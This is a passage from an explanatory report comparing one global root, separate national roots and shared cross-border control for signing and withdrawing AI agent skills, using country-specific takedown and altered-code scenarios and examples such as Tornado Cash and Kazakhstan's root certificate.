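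Root keys alone are not enough, because their holders use them only occasionally and other keys sign the daily list of releases. A government may be able to tamper with that list just by giving an order to whoever runs the signing server. In the shared arrangement, a client would therefore also require Lena's own signature, a log entry and signatures from witnesses in several countries. A local store could add a countersignature to show that it has reviewed the skill and offers it in its country.

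When five of the seven witnesses must sign, a dishonest log needs three dishonest witnesses to show Mei a false history. Two governments with two witnesses each could therefore do this together, though neither could alone. The same two governments could not replace a root key, so the witnesses are a weaker barrier than the root keys. New installations would also stop if three witnesses stopped signing, whether because they were obeying an order or had lost their connection.

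### A takedown ordered in one country

The Bonero-Miner skill is a realistic example because countries disagree about cryptocurrency mining. China has tried to eliminate mining since 2021, while many other countries allow it. China's CNCERT warns of money laundering as well as overloaded computers. China could order the skill's removal while Brazil regards it as legal.

With one global root, China can order Chinese mirrors to delete the skill and can block foreign ones. If China also persuades the root's operator to add the skill to the global withdrawal list, Brazilians lose the skill too. An American order could do this more easily if the operator were American. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding cryptocurrency transfers, and GitHub removed the project's code for users everywhere. GitHub restored the code the following month, after the Treasury explained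 that people could lawfully publish and discuss it.

The global operator can limit the damage by recording the country and reason for each withdrawal. A client would then block malware everywhere and apply a legal ban only where it is in force. GitHub already blocks some content only in the country whose government objected, and publishes many of the orders. But the client has to determine which country it is in, and a user may avoid the ban by changing the country setting. The government will then pressure the mirror or the network instead.

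Separate national roots work well in this case because China's root can drop Bonero-Miner while Brazil's keeps it. They work poorly when a withdrawal should apply to everyone. If Lena withdraws invoice-sorter 1.4 because it leaks passwords, every national registry has to copy the withdrawal, and mirrors of PyPI and npm often fail to do this.

Under shared control, the Chinese store would withdraw its countersignature and stop serving the file. The author's signature and the log entry would remain, so nothing would change in Brazil. Mei's client could show that a Chinese authority had ordered the removal, if the law allowed the store to disclose it. The arrangement isn't meant to get her the skill. If her client required a local countersignature for every skill, the Chinese government could veto any skill she wanted to install. An optional countersignature would be only a recommendation.

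### An order to serve altered code

Courts have tried to make companies sign weakened software. In February 2016, an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI by creating a special version of iPhone software for one phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. A government might similarly want a version of invoice-sorter that sends it Mei's invoices.

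With one global root, the government that controls the operator has an advantage over other governments. If clients accept the registry's signature alone, that government can order the registry to sign an altered version of an extension for Mei, and her client will install it. Other governments can block the registry but can't get its signature. A log with foreign witnesses would force the operator to put the altered version where others can see it.

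National roots give every government that power over its own residents. Mei's client would accept whatever the Chinese root signed, and German users would see nothing odd because their clients would use another root. Kazakhstan tried something similar with web traffic in 2019. Internet providers told customers to install a government root certificate, which allowed the state to read encrypted connections to sites such as Facebook. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate, which they could do because Kazakhstan didn't control them. A national client with a national root would have no such outside check.

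Shared control makes an order to alter an extension harder to carry out secretly. The Chinese store can't produce Lena's signature, so Mei's client would reject an altered copy under Lena's name. A German order could compel Lena to sign the altered version, but she would also have to log it, and the witnesses' governments would have no obvious reason to help hide it. If the Chinese store distributed the altered version under its own name, the log would record that too.

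The client is the weak point, because a government that can order the client's maker to ship an update can remove all these checks at once. Such an update would be easier to detect if several independent makers built reproducible clients and logged their releases.

| Arrangement | Takedown in one country | Order to serve altered code |
|---|---|---|
| One global root | May spread to every country unless withdrawals name the country | Works for the government that controls the operator |
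| Separate national roots | Stays local, but global withdrawals may arrive late | Works for each government at home, with little chance of discovery |
| Shared control | Stays local and leaves a record | Needs the author's signature and a public entry, or control of the client |

Shared control is the best of the three in theory, but no skill registry is known to use it. It needs organisations that will cooperate across borders for years, even when their governments are in conflict, and mirrors that will carry checkpoints to countries that block the witnesses. A modest start would be to have existing mirrors pass on signatures and proofs, and to recruit a few witnesses outside the United States and Europe.

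### For and against local registries

The sovereignty argument starts from the risk of depending on foreign registries. According to Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026), the Chinese government's target is over 90% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2030. If hospitals and factories relied on extensions from a foreign registry, a sanctions order or a broken connection could cut off their security fixes. Something similar happened with website certificates in 2022, when some foreign certificate companies stopped serving sanctioned Russian banks. Russia set up its own certificate authority, but the leading foreign browsers didn't trust it.

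A local registry can also answer to local courts, explain risks in the local language and respond to regional threats such as money-radar. Users seem to value this. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that official warnings pushed many people towards Chinese versions of OpenClaw, which they saw as safer or more controlled.

China is also building identity systems for agents. Its first national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185—2026, include identity codes, accounts and credentials. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) reports the view that foreign protocols such as MCP have not produced a consensus and can't fully meet industry's needs. The credentials identify agents, but a national registry could extend them to skill authors.

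The argument against separate registries is that they divide the work that makes any one of them safe. Lena would have to register in each country, perhaps with a different identity document and signature format, and a volunteer with one free skill might not bother. Strangers could then publish her skill under her name in the countries she had skipped. Researchers who found malware in one registry would have to search the others for it, and searching by hash would miss translated copies. A small country's registry might have nobody reading its log.

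The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because sovereignty requires fewer powers than a separate root provides. A country needs its own copies so that it can keep working when a foreign service fails, and its own reviewers so that it can refuse what its law forbids. It can have both without a local key that can sign changed files as Lena's. A registry in Shenzhen could keep the original names, hashes and signatures, publish its refusals, and sign its translations as its own work. A government that also insisted on the power to replace Lena's signature would have to justify it on grounds other than availability and local law.
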